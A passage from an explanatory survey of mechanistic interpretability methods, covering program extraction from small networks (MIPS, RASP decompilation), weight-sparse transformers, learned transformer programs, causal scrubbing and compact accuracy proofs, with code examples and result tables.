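MIPS starts by training its own network, as simple as possible, rather than decompiling one it is given. One small MLP computes the new hidden state from the old one and the current item, and another computes the output from the hidden state. MIPS searches over about 75 million combinations of sizes for the smallest network that gets every test example right when trained from at least one of five random starting points.

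Next, MIPS simplifies the weights. Rotating or stretching the space of hidden states doesn't change the network's outputs if the weights are adjusted to compensate. Similarly, doubling and halving weights in the opening section left the max network's outputs unchanged. MIPS applies transformations that remove interactions between hidden dimensions where possible, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

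MIPS then looks for whole numbers in the hidden states. Suppose a one-dimensional hidden state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so the values equal 1.5 × k + 0.2 with k = 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the program can store k instead. In several dimensions the points form a slanted grid, which MIPS finds by generalising the same calculation. In other cases the hidden states form 2, 4 or 8 tight clusters, which MIPS treats as one, two or three bits. It tries every way of assigning bit patterns to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 ways for two bits and 40,320 for three, but about 21 trillion for four, so this step can only handle a few bits.

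The network is now a set of lookup tables over integers or bits. For bits, MIPS writes several correct logical formulas and keeps the shortest. For integers, it tries a linear formula first and, if that fails, searches all formulas of up to six symbols, a method called symbolic regression. Finally, MIPS inserts the formulas into a Python template with a loop over the input.

One network had learned to add binary numbers, and from it MIPS recovered the ripple-carry adder, the method taught in school for adding column by column. With the lowest digit first, the method amounts to:

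```
def add(xs, ys):
    carry, out = 0, []
    for x, y in zip(xs, ys):
        total = x + y + carry
        out.append(total % 2)
        carry = total // 2
    return out
```

Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a language for checking proofs about programs, to prove that the extracted adder is correct for all binary numbers, not just those tested. The researchers set up the proof by hand, and it covers only the program. It would also apply to the network only if the hidden states stayed on their clusters for every input of any length.

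Each of the benchmark's 62 tasks requires turning one or two lists of integers into another list. MIPS solved 32 of them, producing a Python program for each that was right every time. Michaud and colleagues had already dropped any task on which they could not train a network to 100% accuracy, so the method failed on nearly half of the networks that had learned their task perfectly.

For comparison, Michaud and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, examples of inputs and outputs and three attempts per task. It solved 30 tasks, and MIPS solved 13 that it did not. That result dates from January 2024 and is weak evidence of what language models can do now. GPT-4 Turbo also had a different task, which was to guess a program from examples without seeing the neural network that MIPS worked from. The researchers wrote that their benchmark could never show MIPS to be better than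 a language model. They were only asking whether MIPS could solve some tasks that a language model could not.

MIPS's failures are more informative. In some networks the hidden states almost formed a grid, but noise put a few wrong integers into the lookup table. A person can still see the formula in such a table, but a search for one that fits every entry finds nothing. MIPS also failed when networks used continuous quantities instead of integers, as they did in tasks that ask for the majority value so far. These networks may well have used a simple method that MIPS had no way to express.

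### Rewriting a trained transformer

RASP can easily compute majorities, because its aggregate operation computes averages. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted RASP programs from small transformers trained in the ordinary way, without the discrete parts that some researchers build into networks to make them readable. They start with an enormous program that is exactly equivalent to the network and then delete as much of it as they can, so they don't have to guess the program from the weights.

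D-RASP, a dialect of RASP, is closer to a real transformer than the original language is. Its `select` operation gives each pair of positions a numerical score instead of a yes or no, and `aggregate` turns the scores into proportions, as attention does. Programs start from two variables, `token` and `pos`, which represent the token and its position as lists of zeros with a single 1. A final operation, `project`, converts variables into scores for the possible next tokens.

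The rewriting depends on keeping contributions separate. The vector that enters the first layer is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, so an attention score between two positions splits into four parts: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each part becomes one select line. The researchers multiply the relevant weights together in advance, which gives, for example, a table with one row and one column per token, where each entry is the score between two tokens. The network's vectors might have 256 dimensions with no individual meaning, but these dimensions don't appear in the table.

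Layer norm makes programs harder to extract because it prevents the contributions to a vector from being separated. It subtracts the vector's average and then divides by its spread, which depends on all the contributions together. Huang and colleagues replace the division with multiplication by a constant. They prove that if this replacement doesn't change what a GPT-2-style network computes, some D-RASP program computes exactly the same function, and they show how to construct that program from the weights.

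This program grows exponentially with depth. A network with four layers of four heads begins with two variables. In each layer, every head makes a new version of each variable it can read. The MLP layer then doubles the total when the researchers split it into one function per input, so the number of variables grows tenfold with each layer. The heads in the fourth layer can read 2,000 variables. Each head needs a select line for every pair of variables, or 16 million lines for the four heads. The whole program has 16,201,616 lines.

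Huang and colleagues prune in stages, so they never write all of this out. They first prune connections between whole heads and layers, then unfold what is left into separate paths and prune those, and finally prune the individual select lines. At each stage they give every connection an adjustable gate. Training pushes the gates towards closing while penalising any change in the network's output, and a learned constant replaces each path that is cut. This is ablation applied to thousands of connections at once. By varying how strongly the training favours closed gates, they obtain programs ranging from long and accurate to short and rough.

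They then try to replace the remaining tables and functions with primitives, which are simple operations from a library. For example, the primitive `k == q` gives a high score wherever two values are equal. They accept a primitive only if the program still agrees with the network. If no primitive fits a table, they look for a sparse table of whole numbers, and if none fits an MLP function, they inspect its inputs and outputs by eye.

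The 16-million-line program came from a network trained to find the most frequent character in a string. Pruning reduced it to three lines:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp == out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

With no selector, aggregate weights all positions equally, so `a1` holds the share of each character in the input. For "abac" that is 50% for a and 25% each for b and c. The next line uses each character's share as its score, and the last line turns the scores into probabilities. Another network for the task had only one layer, and its 56-line program shrank to the same three lines.

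A program with few lines can still be large, because a single line may contain a large table. The sorting task uses 150 different numbers, so a table that compares numbers with one another has at least 22,500 entries. Replacing such a table with a primitive makes it trivial to read, but in the published programs primitives replaced only 34% of select operations, 30% of project operations and 19% of MLP functions. Many of the other tables show a clear pattern when drawn as a picture. In the sorting program, the scores are highest for numbers slightly larger than the current one and fall for numbers beyond that, so the network fetches the next number up. Extraction is still only partly automatic, because a person has to look at the picture and describe the pattern in words.

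Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program makes the same prediction as the network on at least 90% of inputs. The two must agree at every position that counts towards the task, so a single difference in a copied list of a hundred numbers makes that input a mismatch. They say they chose the 90% threshold by common sense. The successful programs average 95% agreement.

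That is too loose to explain a network's mistakes. One of their copying networks gets about 99% of long inputs right, so a program could disagree with it on ten times as many inputs as the network gets wrong and still pass. The programs also contain constants and MLP functions that the researchers fitted to the network's behaviour. Still, the programs are better evidence about the network's steps than a learned decompiler's output, because each surviving line corresponds to a path through the network, and the pruned network keeps working with only those paths.

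### Copying a list, line by line

In the unique-copy task, the network reads a list of different numbers and a separator, and then has to repeat the list and finish with an end marker. Leaving out some special handling of the markers, the extracted program works like this:

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k == q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k == q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
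logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp == out))
prediction = softmax(logits1 + bias)
```

In each select, `q` is the value at the current position and `k` is the value at the position it is compared with, which can be the current one or any earlier one. Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has so far repeated 14 and 23.

- `s1` picks out, for each position, the position just before it.
- `a1` fetches the token from there, so every position now has a record of its predecessor. The 6 in the original list has the record 23.
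- `s2` compares the current token, 23, with all the records up to this point. Only the 6 has a matching record.
- `a2` fetches the token at the matching position, which is 6.
- `logits1` gives 6 the highest score.
- `prediction` adds a constant bias towards the end marker and turns the scores into probabilities. The bias is too small to matter here. After the final 9 there is no further number to fetch, and the bias then makes the end marker win.

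Just after the separator, the network has no earlier number to go by, and the special handling makes it start with the first number in the list.

This is the induction head from the opening section, but here a general procedure extracted it. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) had already presented a hand-written RASP program for copying unique tokens, and Huang and colleagues report that the extracted program uses the same mechanism.

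The program also shows why no number in the list can repeat. If 23 appeared twice, two positions would have the record 23, and `a2` would contain a mixture of the tokens at both positions. Huang and colleagues also trained networks on a version of the task with only two symbols, where repeats are unavoidable, and none could copy lists longer than those in training.

Some of the other programs contain tricks that would be easy to miss in the weights. One network checks strings of brackets nested up to four deep. Whether another opening bracket is allowed depends on how many brackets are still open, but attention computes averages, not counts. The network gets around this by using the marker at the start of the string, which occurs exactly once, so its share of the string is the share of a single token. An opening bracket is allowed if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing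 ones is less than four times the marker's share.

### Which networks can be decompiled

The researchers trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Working correctly on the longer inputs is called length generalisation. Zhou and colleagues had conjectured that transformers achieve it on tasks that have a short RASP program. Earlier work supported the conjecture by showing that such programs exist for the relevant tasks, but a network could still have solved them another way.

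Huang and colleagues trained networks on eleven algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying. On eight of them, at least one network generalised to longer inputs, and the researchers decompiled networks for all eight. On the other three (parity, binary addition and copying with repeats), no network generalised and decompilation failed. They also trained networks on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by simple rules. Networks generalised on 14 of these, and decompilation succeeded on nine of those 14. It failed on the three languages where networks did not generalise.

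In this main comparison, the method failed on every network that did not generalise. Bakalova (2026) writes in a blog post with the same title as the paper that such models cannot be decompiled, but the paper's results show a strong tendency with exceptions in both directions. The researchers trained ten networks from different random starting points on each of the eight tasks. On one task, which interleaves three majority problems, none of the ten generalised but two were decompiled. On reverse copying, eight generalised and nine were decompiled. Some networks also generalised without being decompiled. All ten that copied lists with unique pairs of neighbours generalised, but only seven were decompiled.

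On the task of finding the most frequent character, all ten networks from the repeated runs gave the same program, although pruning had left seven different sets of connections. Different circuits can give the same program because it does not record which head or layer performs each operation. In other cases, the programs differ. Of two networks that copy lists with unique pairs, one combines three neighbouring tokens in an MLP layer, while the other uses only attention.

 

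Huang and colleagues' method fails on networks that don't generalise. They regard this as a finding about transformers rather than a defect in the method, because they think such networks probably rely on heuristics that no short program can capture.

Some of their additional experiments support this. They saved versions of a copying network during training. One was right on 99.9% of short inputs but only 81% of the longest, and they could not decompile it, though they could decompile the final version, at 99%. They also tested six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones, this time requiring the program to match the network only on short inputs. That let them decompile three of the six. The methods used by the other three networks seem to be tangled even on inputs they get right. The three programs they recovered did not explain why those networks fail on longer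 inputs, because the programs stop matching the networks there.

The argument is weaker for any single failure, since the method may be unable to express the network's algorithm. The method also failed on five formal languages where the networks generalised, each time because replacing layer norm with a constant changed the network's behaviour too much. One of these languages consists of brackets nested up to three deep. Its network was right on every test input at all lengths, and the method succeeded at depths of two, four and twelve, so it would be odd if depth three alone had no short program. For another of the five, though, theory predicts that no program exists in a closely related dialect. When the researchers let the networks keep their original layer norm, most of those the method had failed on still needed a large share of their connections, which suggests that layer norm was not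 the only obstacle.

All of these networks were small and trained on a single task. They also used GPT-2's way of encoding positions, which most newer language models have abandoned. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be a simple RASP program, because its training text is so varied. They consider it plausible that language models contain short programs for particular tasks, as induction heads suggest, but they have not tested this. Other researchers have tried to write a separate program for each attention head in a language model.

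## Networks trained to be readable, and what they give up

Researchers can also train a network under restrictions that make it easier to read. These restrictions usually make the network less accurate or increase the compute needed to run it. Researchers can measure these effects by training an ordinary network on the same data and comparing the two.

### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which most weights are zero. An ordinary, or dense, network can spread one concept over many neurons because nothing limits how many connections it uses. When connections are limited, spreading a concept leaves fewer weights for the network's other computations.

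Their models resemble GPT-2 and were trained to continue Python code. After each training step, the procedure keeps the weights with the largest magnitude in each table and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps falls gradually over the first half of training, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. The limit on activations is milder, with about a quarter allowed to be nonzero at any point. The table that scores each possible next token from the current token alone stays dense. It is easy to read as it is, and keeping it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

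To find circuits, the team wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. They divided the network into nodes, such as single neurons, and edges, the nonzero weights between nodes. They then pruned nodes with adjustable gates, much as Huang and colleagues pruned connections, and froze each pruned node at its average value over the training text. The goal was the smallest circuit that reached a low loss on the task, usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

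### The circuit that closes a quotation mark

A Python string that opens with a double quote has to close with one, and likewise for single quotes. In these models an opening bracket and quote form one token, either `("` or `('`. The circuit that picks the closing quote has 12 nodes and nine edges:

- One channel of the residual stream marks the token `('` and another marks `("`. Four edges connect these two channels to two neurons in the first MLP layer.
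- Two edges write the neurons' results to two new channels. The first, a quote detector, is positive for both tokens. The second gives the quote's type and is positive for `("` and negative for `('`.
- Two edges lead from these channels to an attention head in a later layer. The detector determines which position the head attends to, and the type is what it copies from there.
- The last edge writes the copied value to a channel at the current position. A positive value favours a closing double quote and a negative one a single quote.

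With round numbers in place of the trained weights, the circuit is this program:

```
detector = {'("': 1, "('": 1}
kind     = {'("': 1, "('": -1}

def double_quote_score(tokens):
    att = [exp(10 * detector.get(t, 0)) for t in tokens]
    total = sum(a * kind.get(t, 0) for a, t in zip(att, tokens))
    return total / sum(att)
```

The score is 0.999 for a string that opens with `("` and continues for 20 more tokens. Without the detector, the head would average over all 21 tokens equally, and the score would be 0.05.

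The model still did the task almost perfectly when the team froze everything outside the circuit, but it failed when they removed the circuit and kept the rest. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in total, so they are probably used for other tasks as well. Throughout the training text, one node, which Gao and colleagues say they cherry-picked, is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere.

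Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an open-bracket signal over the text so far, and a second head applies a threshold that only nested lists exceed. The average shrinks as the text gets longer. Two open brackets in 20 tokens give 0.1, but two in 200 give 0.01, so the model should mistake a very long nested list for a flat one. Unclosed brackets in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model mistake a flat list for a nested one. Gao and colleagues tested both predictions, and the model made both mistakes. This is better evidence for the explanation than a good score on the task, because a program that counted brackets correctly would match the model on ordinary inputs but make neither error.

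The team spent about one researcher-day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. The third tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. It uses two attention heads that work much like an induction head, but the team could only partly explain it. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

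### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with similar loss on the training text and found that the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. Much of the difference comes from hardware. Graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, so they waste most of their work on a table with only a few scattered nonzero entries. Better software could narrow the gap, but the researchers argue that it cannot close it, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

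At a fixed total size, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, since there are more places to put the same number of connections. But the team found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text improves predictions but generally makes the circuits larger.

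Circuit size is also an imperfect measure of how well a model is understood. In the harder tasks, some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions. Freezing nodes at their average is a fairly lenient test. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with its value on another input and swaps activations that the explanation treats as equivalent. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass it.

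A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights in one of OpenAI's coding models, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually in the sparse models, but not in the dense ones. This supports the claim that sparsity makes networks more readable, but it also means that a dense network probably cannot be read in the same way.

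### Bridges to a dense model

Since dense models need so much less compute, Gao and colleagues want to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They train the sparse model alongside the dense one and connect the two with bridges. Before each attention or MLP layer, a bridge translates activations between the two models, in either direction. Training penalises translation errors. It also runs inputs through the first part of one model, across a bridge and through the rest of the other, and penalises any difference between the resulting output and the dense model's.

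The team tried this on dense and sparse models with four layers each. On a double-quoted string, they set the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value it would have for a single quote, then carried the change across a bridge to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In a second test, they altered a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to produce a colon, though the effect was weaker.

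These results show that the sparse model can help locate information the dense model uses. Bridges translate activations but don't examine the dense model's weights, so the results don't show whether the dense model processes this information through the same nine connections. Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary. To save computing power, they suggest training a bridged model on a narrow but important kind of text, such as examples of deception or refusal.

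### Transformers that convert to Python

A person still has to work out what the nodes in a sparse circuit mean. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) imposed stricter limits so that software can convert the trained network into Python. The residual stream keeps named variables separate, as in a network compiled by Tracr. An attention head selects a single position by matching one variable against a second, then copies a third from that position. Some heads count matching positions instead. Each MLP is a lookup table on two variables.

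Training adjusts weights in small steps, but a choice such as which variable to read can't be changed gradually. Each choice therefore starts as a mixture of all the options, and training sharpens the mixture until one option dominates. The researchers then keep only the most likely option for each choice. The resulting network always gives the same output as its Python program.

Friedman and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks with short inputs (up to 8 tokens, or 16 for tasks about brackets). They scored each output token separately. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained new programs and counted an answer as correct only if every token was correct.

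| Task | Tokens right (Friedman and colleagues) | Lines of Python after simplification | Whole answers right (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often each symbol occurs | 100% | 160 | 100% |
| Sort | 99.8% | 635 | 100% |
| Reverse | 99.8% | 713 | 99.8% |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.3% | 892 | 98.6% |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.1% | 733 | 95.8% |
| Count symbols that occur equally often | 98.4% | 423 | 97.5% |
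| List symbols by frequency | 75.7% | 666 | 16.5% |

The line counts are for the programs of Friedman and colleagues. Ordinary transformers did better on most of these tasks, except the two kinds of counting. When Friedman and colleagues doubled the input length and the number of symbols, both kinds of network got worse, and in the hardest case the gap between them grew to more than 50 percentage points.

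On real text the programs were more competitive. They scored 76.1 at finding names in news articles, against 70.5 for an ordinary transformer. On four sentence-classification datasets, they were within a point of the transformer on three and three points behind on the fourth. The classification results are weaker evidence of the programs' ability than they seem, because a simple method that only looks at which words occur came within about a point of the programs on three of the four datasets.

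Training seems to be the main obstacle, since it fails to find correct programs that exist. On a larger version of the reversing task, networks that started from random values got only about 24% of tokens right. When the researchers fixed the attention heads and the MLP's choice of inputs by hand, following a known solution, and let training fill in the rest, accuracy reached 99.9% in two of three runs and 81% in the third.

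### Exact code that is hard to understand

The RASP program for sorting in the previous section has four lines. Friedman and colleagues examined a learned sorting program of about 300 lines, not counting the weights of its final step, and found a collection of rules of thumb. For positions near the start of the output, for example, one attention head looks for a 1, and for later positions it looks for a 4. It then raises the score of whichever it finds. The code describes exactly what the network computes, but it contains no short method for sorting that a reader could learn.

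Even so, readable code can reveal mistakes that tests miss. One program for counting symbols was right on all of its test inputs, but Lee and colleagues used a solver to search for errors and found that it fails on seven copies of the number 4. The code shows that the program counts the seven copies correctly but answers six, because its list of possible answers stops there. No training example had needed a seven. Another program of the same design was wrong on 42 inputs, each with a value that occurs six or seven times. The team added examples with larger counts and trained five new networks, which were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven numbers.

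Their analysis of the frequency task was less successful. Given the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, one program correctly counted four 4s but returned 4, 4, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1. Its final step multiplies this count by a learned weight for each possible answer, which lowered the score of 3 by 8.6 but that of 4 by only 1.4. Without this step, 3 would have scored higher, by 15.9 to 15.8. The counting step is easy to read, but the mistake comes from a table of weights like those in an ordinary network. Lee and colleagues can explain particular wrong answers this way, but they have not recovered the whole ranking method.

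Sharpening the choices can also destroy what a network has learned. Partway through training, one network for addition got 90.5% of answers right while its choices were still mixtures, but the program extracted from it at that point got 14.2% right. Better training examples raised the accuracy of the best addition programs at the end of training from 2.7% to 76.3%.

### Formulas from a discrete transformer

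*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Discrete Transformer, a network designed to convert into a shorter program. Each variable in its residual stream is a single number. Attention heads only copy numbers from one position to another, and each small MLP takes two numbers and returns one. After training, software checks whether each head copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest of the recent values. Symbolic regression, which MIPS also uses, then searches for a formula that fits each MLP. This step is approximate, whereas the conversion of Transformer Programs is exact.

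Most of the tasks come from the MIPS benchmark, but Zhang and colleagues left out any whose rule their formulas could not express. On the 24 tasks with whole-number answers, 20 of their programs were 100% accurate, compared with 21 for MIPS. They also extracted accurate programs for five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS cannot handle. Since the comparison is with MIPS, it doesn't measure how much the restrictions reduce performance relative to an ordinary transformer.

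One network learned to return the larger of the last two numbers, and its program simplifies to b + ReLU(a − b), the formula from the opening section. The raw code contains coefficients such as −2.21 and 0.88 that nearly cancel out. The formula appears only after rounding, which would also remove any small error like the one that made the example network fail on one input in eight.

The length of a program depends heavily on the size of the network. With one layer and one head, the program for adding the last two numbers was 22 lines long. A larger, four-layer network produced 78 lines for the same task because several heads fetched the same number. A penalty on the output weights reduced the program to 22 lines again. All of these networks were small, and most worked on sequences of ten items. Zhang and colleagues expect that tasks which combine information from many positions may need more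 layers as the input grows.

### From readable networks to ordinary ones

Gao and colleagues think it plausible that sparse and dense transformers share recurring circuit patterns, in which case researchers could use sparse models to learn what to look for in dense ones. They found that sparse and dense models do poorly on the same tokens about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starts. This is weak evidence, because some tokens are hard to predict by any method. The bracket circuit provides better evidence, because dense models of similar capability also made mistakes on very long nested lists, as one would expect if they average too.

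But restrictions can change which algorithm a network learns. When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs from their network for finding the larger number, it stopped using the formula and learned an attention head that picks the larger number directly. When Zhong and colleagues held attention constant, networks switched from the Clock algorithm to the Pizza algorithm. Forcing weights to zero is also a restriction, so a circuit found in a sparse model is only a hypothesis about a dense model until someone tests it on the dense model.

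The programs that Huang and colleagues extracted from ordinary small transformers provide a rough check on whether readable networks learn the same methods as ordinary ones. In two cases the methods were much the same. A two-layer Transformer Program contained an induction head, as the ordinary copying network did, and OpenAI's sparse model and an ordinary bracket-checking network both rely on averages of brackets. For sorting, however, the ordinary network fetches the next larger number, while the Transformer Program uses its long list of rules about particular numbers and positions. The two sorting tasks were not identical, and the Transformer Program handled much shorter lists, so the restrictions that make it readable may not be the only reason for the difference.

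## Accounting for a small network's accuracy

Gao and colleagues predicted two kinds of mistake from their bracket circuit, and the model made both, but they did not predict how often it would make them. An error rate is harder to predict because everything a network does can affect it, including whatever the explanation leaves out. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made an early attempt to measure how much an explanation leaves out. Later researchers tried to derive a network's accuracy from its weights, first as a guaranteed minimum and then as an estimate.

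### Scrubbing a bracket checker

*Causal scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) describes Redwood's test, which OpenAI's sparse circuits do not fully pass. Researchers write an explanation as a diagram of steps and match each step to a part of the network. If two inputs give the same result at some step, the matching part of the network should work equally well with its activation from either input. Parts that don't appear in the diagram should work with activations from any input. The test works backwards from the output, replacing activations with randomly chosen ones that the explanation allows. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.

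The team prefers swapping in activations from another input to setting activations to zero. A part of the network may never output zero in normal use, so zeroing it can do damage unrelated to the information it carries. An activation from another input has a normal value but carries the wrong information.

The main test case was a three-layer transformer, with two attention heads per layer, that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The team had already analysed it by hand. The network reads the string from right to left and, at each position, computes the share of opening brackets from there to the end. A string is balanced if that share never exceeds a half and equals a half for the whole string. For "(())" the shares are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2. For "())(" the first share is 1, so the string is unbalanced, even though half its brackets are opening ones.

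According to the team's explanation, two heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A third head checks that the share of opening brackets from each position to the end stays low enough. If the explanation is right, the network should still answer that "(())" is balanced when the heads' outputs are replaced with their outputs from certain unbalanced strings. The first two heads' outputs can come from "())(", which passes their checks, and the third head's output can come from "()))", where the share never exceeds a quarter.

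To score an explanation, the team compares the network's loss after scrubbing with two reference points. The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer, averaged over many strings. The intact network's loss counts as 100%, and the loss after shuffling the right answers among the strings counts as 0%:

loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − intact loss)

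| What the test uses | Loss | Loss recovered | Strings classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% | 99.99% |
| Claim about which heads make which check | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, plus how two heads check the total | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| The same, plus how the third head checks every position | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| All of these claims together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
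| A constant guess that ignores the brackets | 0.57 | 87% | 74% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The percentages make the explanation look better than it is. About 26% of the strings are balanced, and a rule that always gives a 26% probability of balance would recover 87% of the loss, more than the full explanation does. The percentages are so high because the network is nearly certain of every answer, so shuffling the answers produces the enormous loss that counts as 0% recovered. But with the full explanation, the network still classifies 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Much of its high loss comes from being confidently wrong on the rest.

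Scores fall as explanations become more detailed, because more detail allows more swaps. A single run under the full explanation can combine activations from 51 different strings. The third head receives a separately chosen activation for each position, and one false alarm makes it reject the string, so small inaccuracies at individual positions add up to a large error in the whole explanation. If each of 40 positions had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the network would reject a third of the balanced strings.

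A mistaken explanation can also score well. The team first supposed that two of the heads only compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets. That version recovered 88%, and the error became apparent only when a corrected version, in which the heads also check the first bracket, recovered 93%. Chan and colleagues note that the method can accept explanations that are wrong or incomplete in important ways, and they suggest having an opponent try to make an explanation fail by adding detail to it.

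They also tested the usual account of induction heads. In a two-layer, attention-only language model, it recovered only 35% of the loss on text where induction was likely to help. Allowing information to flow along several more paths raised the figure to 86%. The account in the opening section therefore describes fairly well what induction heads do on random repeated tokens, but in this model it covered only part of what they do on ordinary text.

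The team later became more doubtful about the work. A few months after publication, a team member commented that they regretted assuming the meaning of these numbers was clear. In a later review, Buck Shlegeris wrote that the work's main contribution was negative results about interpretability, and that these results led Redwood to stop working on interpretability.

### Proving a minimum accuracy

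Causal scrubbing fills in the unexplained parts of a network at random. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that those parts behave as badly as possible. If the network would still give the right answer for an input, this proves that it is right on that input. Counting such inputs gives a minimum for the network's accuracy. This minimum has a definite meaning, unlike "loss recovered".

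Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head, no MLP layer and about 8,300 weights, and they are right 99.92% of the time on average. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copies what it attends to. If the largest number is 40 and the other three are all 39, the 40 gets 53% of the attention, which is about the smallest share the largest number can get when the other three are all smaller.

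The network has 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to try them all. Doing so proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. To see how much of this computation an explanation can save, Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute its guarantee.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
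| Check three numbers at a time | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check two numbers at a time | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Suppose the input is 50, 7, 31, 20. The proof treats the last number separately because the head computes its attention from that position. It checks simpler inputs that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other, such as 50, 7, 7, 20 and 50, 31, 31, 20. If the network is right on all the simpler inputs made from these numbers, it must also be right on the original input. If it fails on any of them, the proof counts the original as a failure, even though the network may get it right, so the guaranteed accuracy is lower than the true accuracy.

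The third proof avoids analyzing three numbers together. It relies on further facts about the network, such as that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its own size and hardly at all on the last number in the list. Where two parts of the calculation share a number, the proof bounds each part separately, so it may assume a different worst value for that number in each, which can weaken the guarantee. The refinement in the table reduces this effect by splitting a part that barely depends on one of its inputs into an average and a small remainder, so that only the remainder has to take its worst value. This doubles the guaranteed accuracy for about the same amount of computation.

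Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 networks. Shorter proofs generally needed more understanding of the network and gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees tended to be stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. For example, the attention scores mostly follow a single pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next one. Proofs that relied on that pattern gave stronger guarantees for networks where it was more dominant, though with a lot of scatter. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

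### Why small errors add up

The method's main weakness appeared in the same attention scores, which come from multiplying several tables of weights together. Replacing the product with its strongest pattern leaves only a small error. Simplifying each table before multiplying saves more work and also leaves a small error in each, but the proof then has to allow for the worst way these errors could combine. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

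If 10,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 1 in size. If they all have the same sign, the total is 100, and a proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for that. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors cancel in a neural network. If so, an explanation could correctly describe every pattern in a network and still prove almost nothing about the network's accuracy.

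Compact proofs have nevertheless been useful for finding gaps in explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* used such proofs to show that the coset account of group multiplication was incomplete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the rotation account of modular addition described what the MLP layer produces but not how. It tries to explain how the layer's ReLU neurons do this, and supports its explanation with a formal proof.

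The transformers that Gross and colleagues studied had no MLP layers or layer norm, and the proofs gave no new kind of insight into them. One remedy they propose is to replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. ARC, which funded their project, has adopted this approach.

### Estimating accuracy without running the network

In January 2026 ARC published AlgZoo, a set of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 weights, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. ARC holds that explaining such a network amounts to producing a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, which is an estimate deduced from the network's structure and weights. Running the network on examples and counting the right answers also gives an estimate, but only by generalising from those examples.

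A mechanistic estimate can be very crude. If a network has to choose one of ten positions, someone who has not looked at its weights might put its accuracy at 10%. ARC therefore uses two ways to tell good estimates from bad ones.

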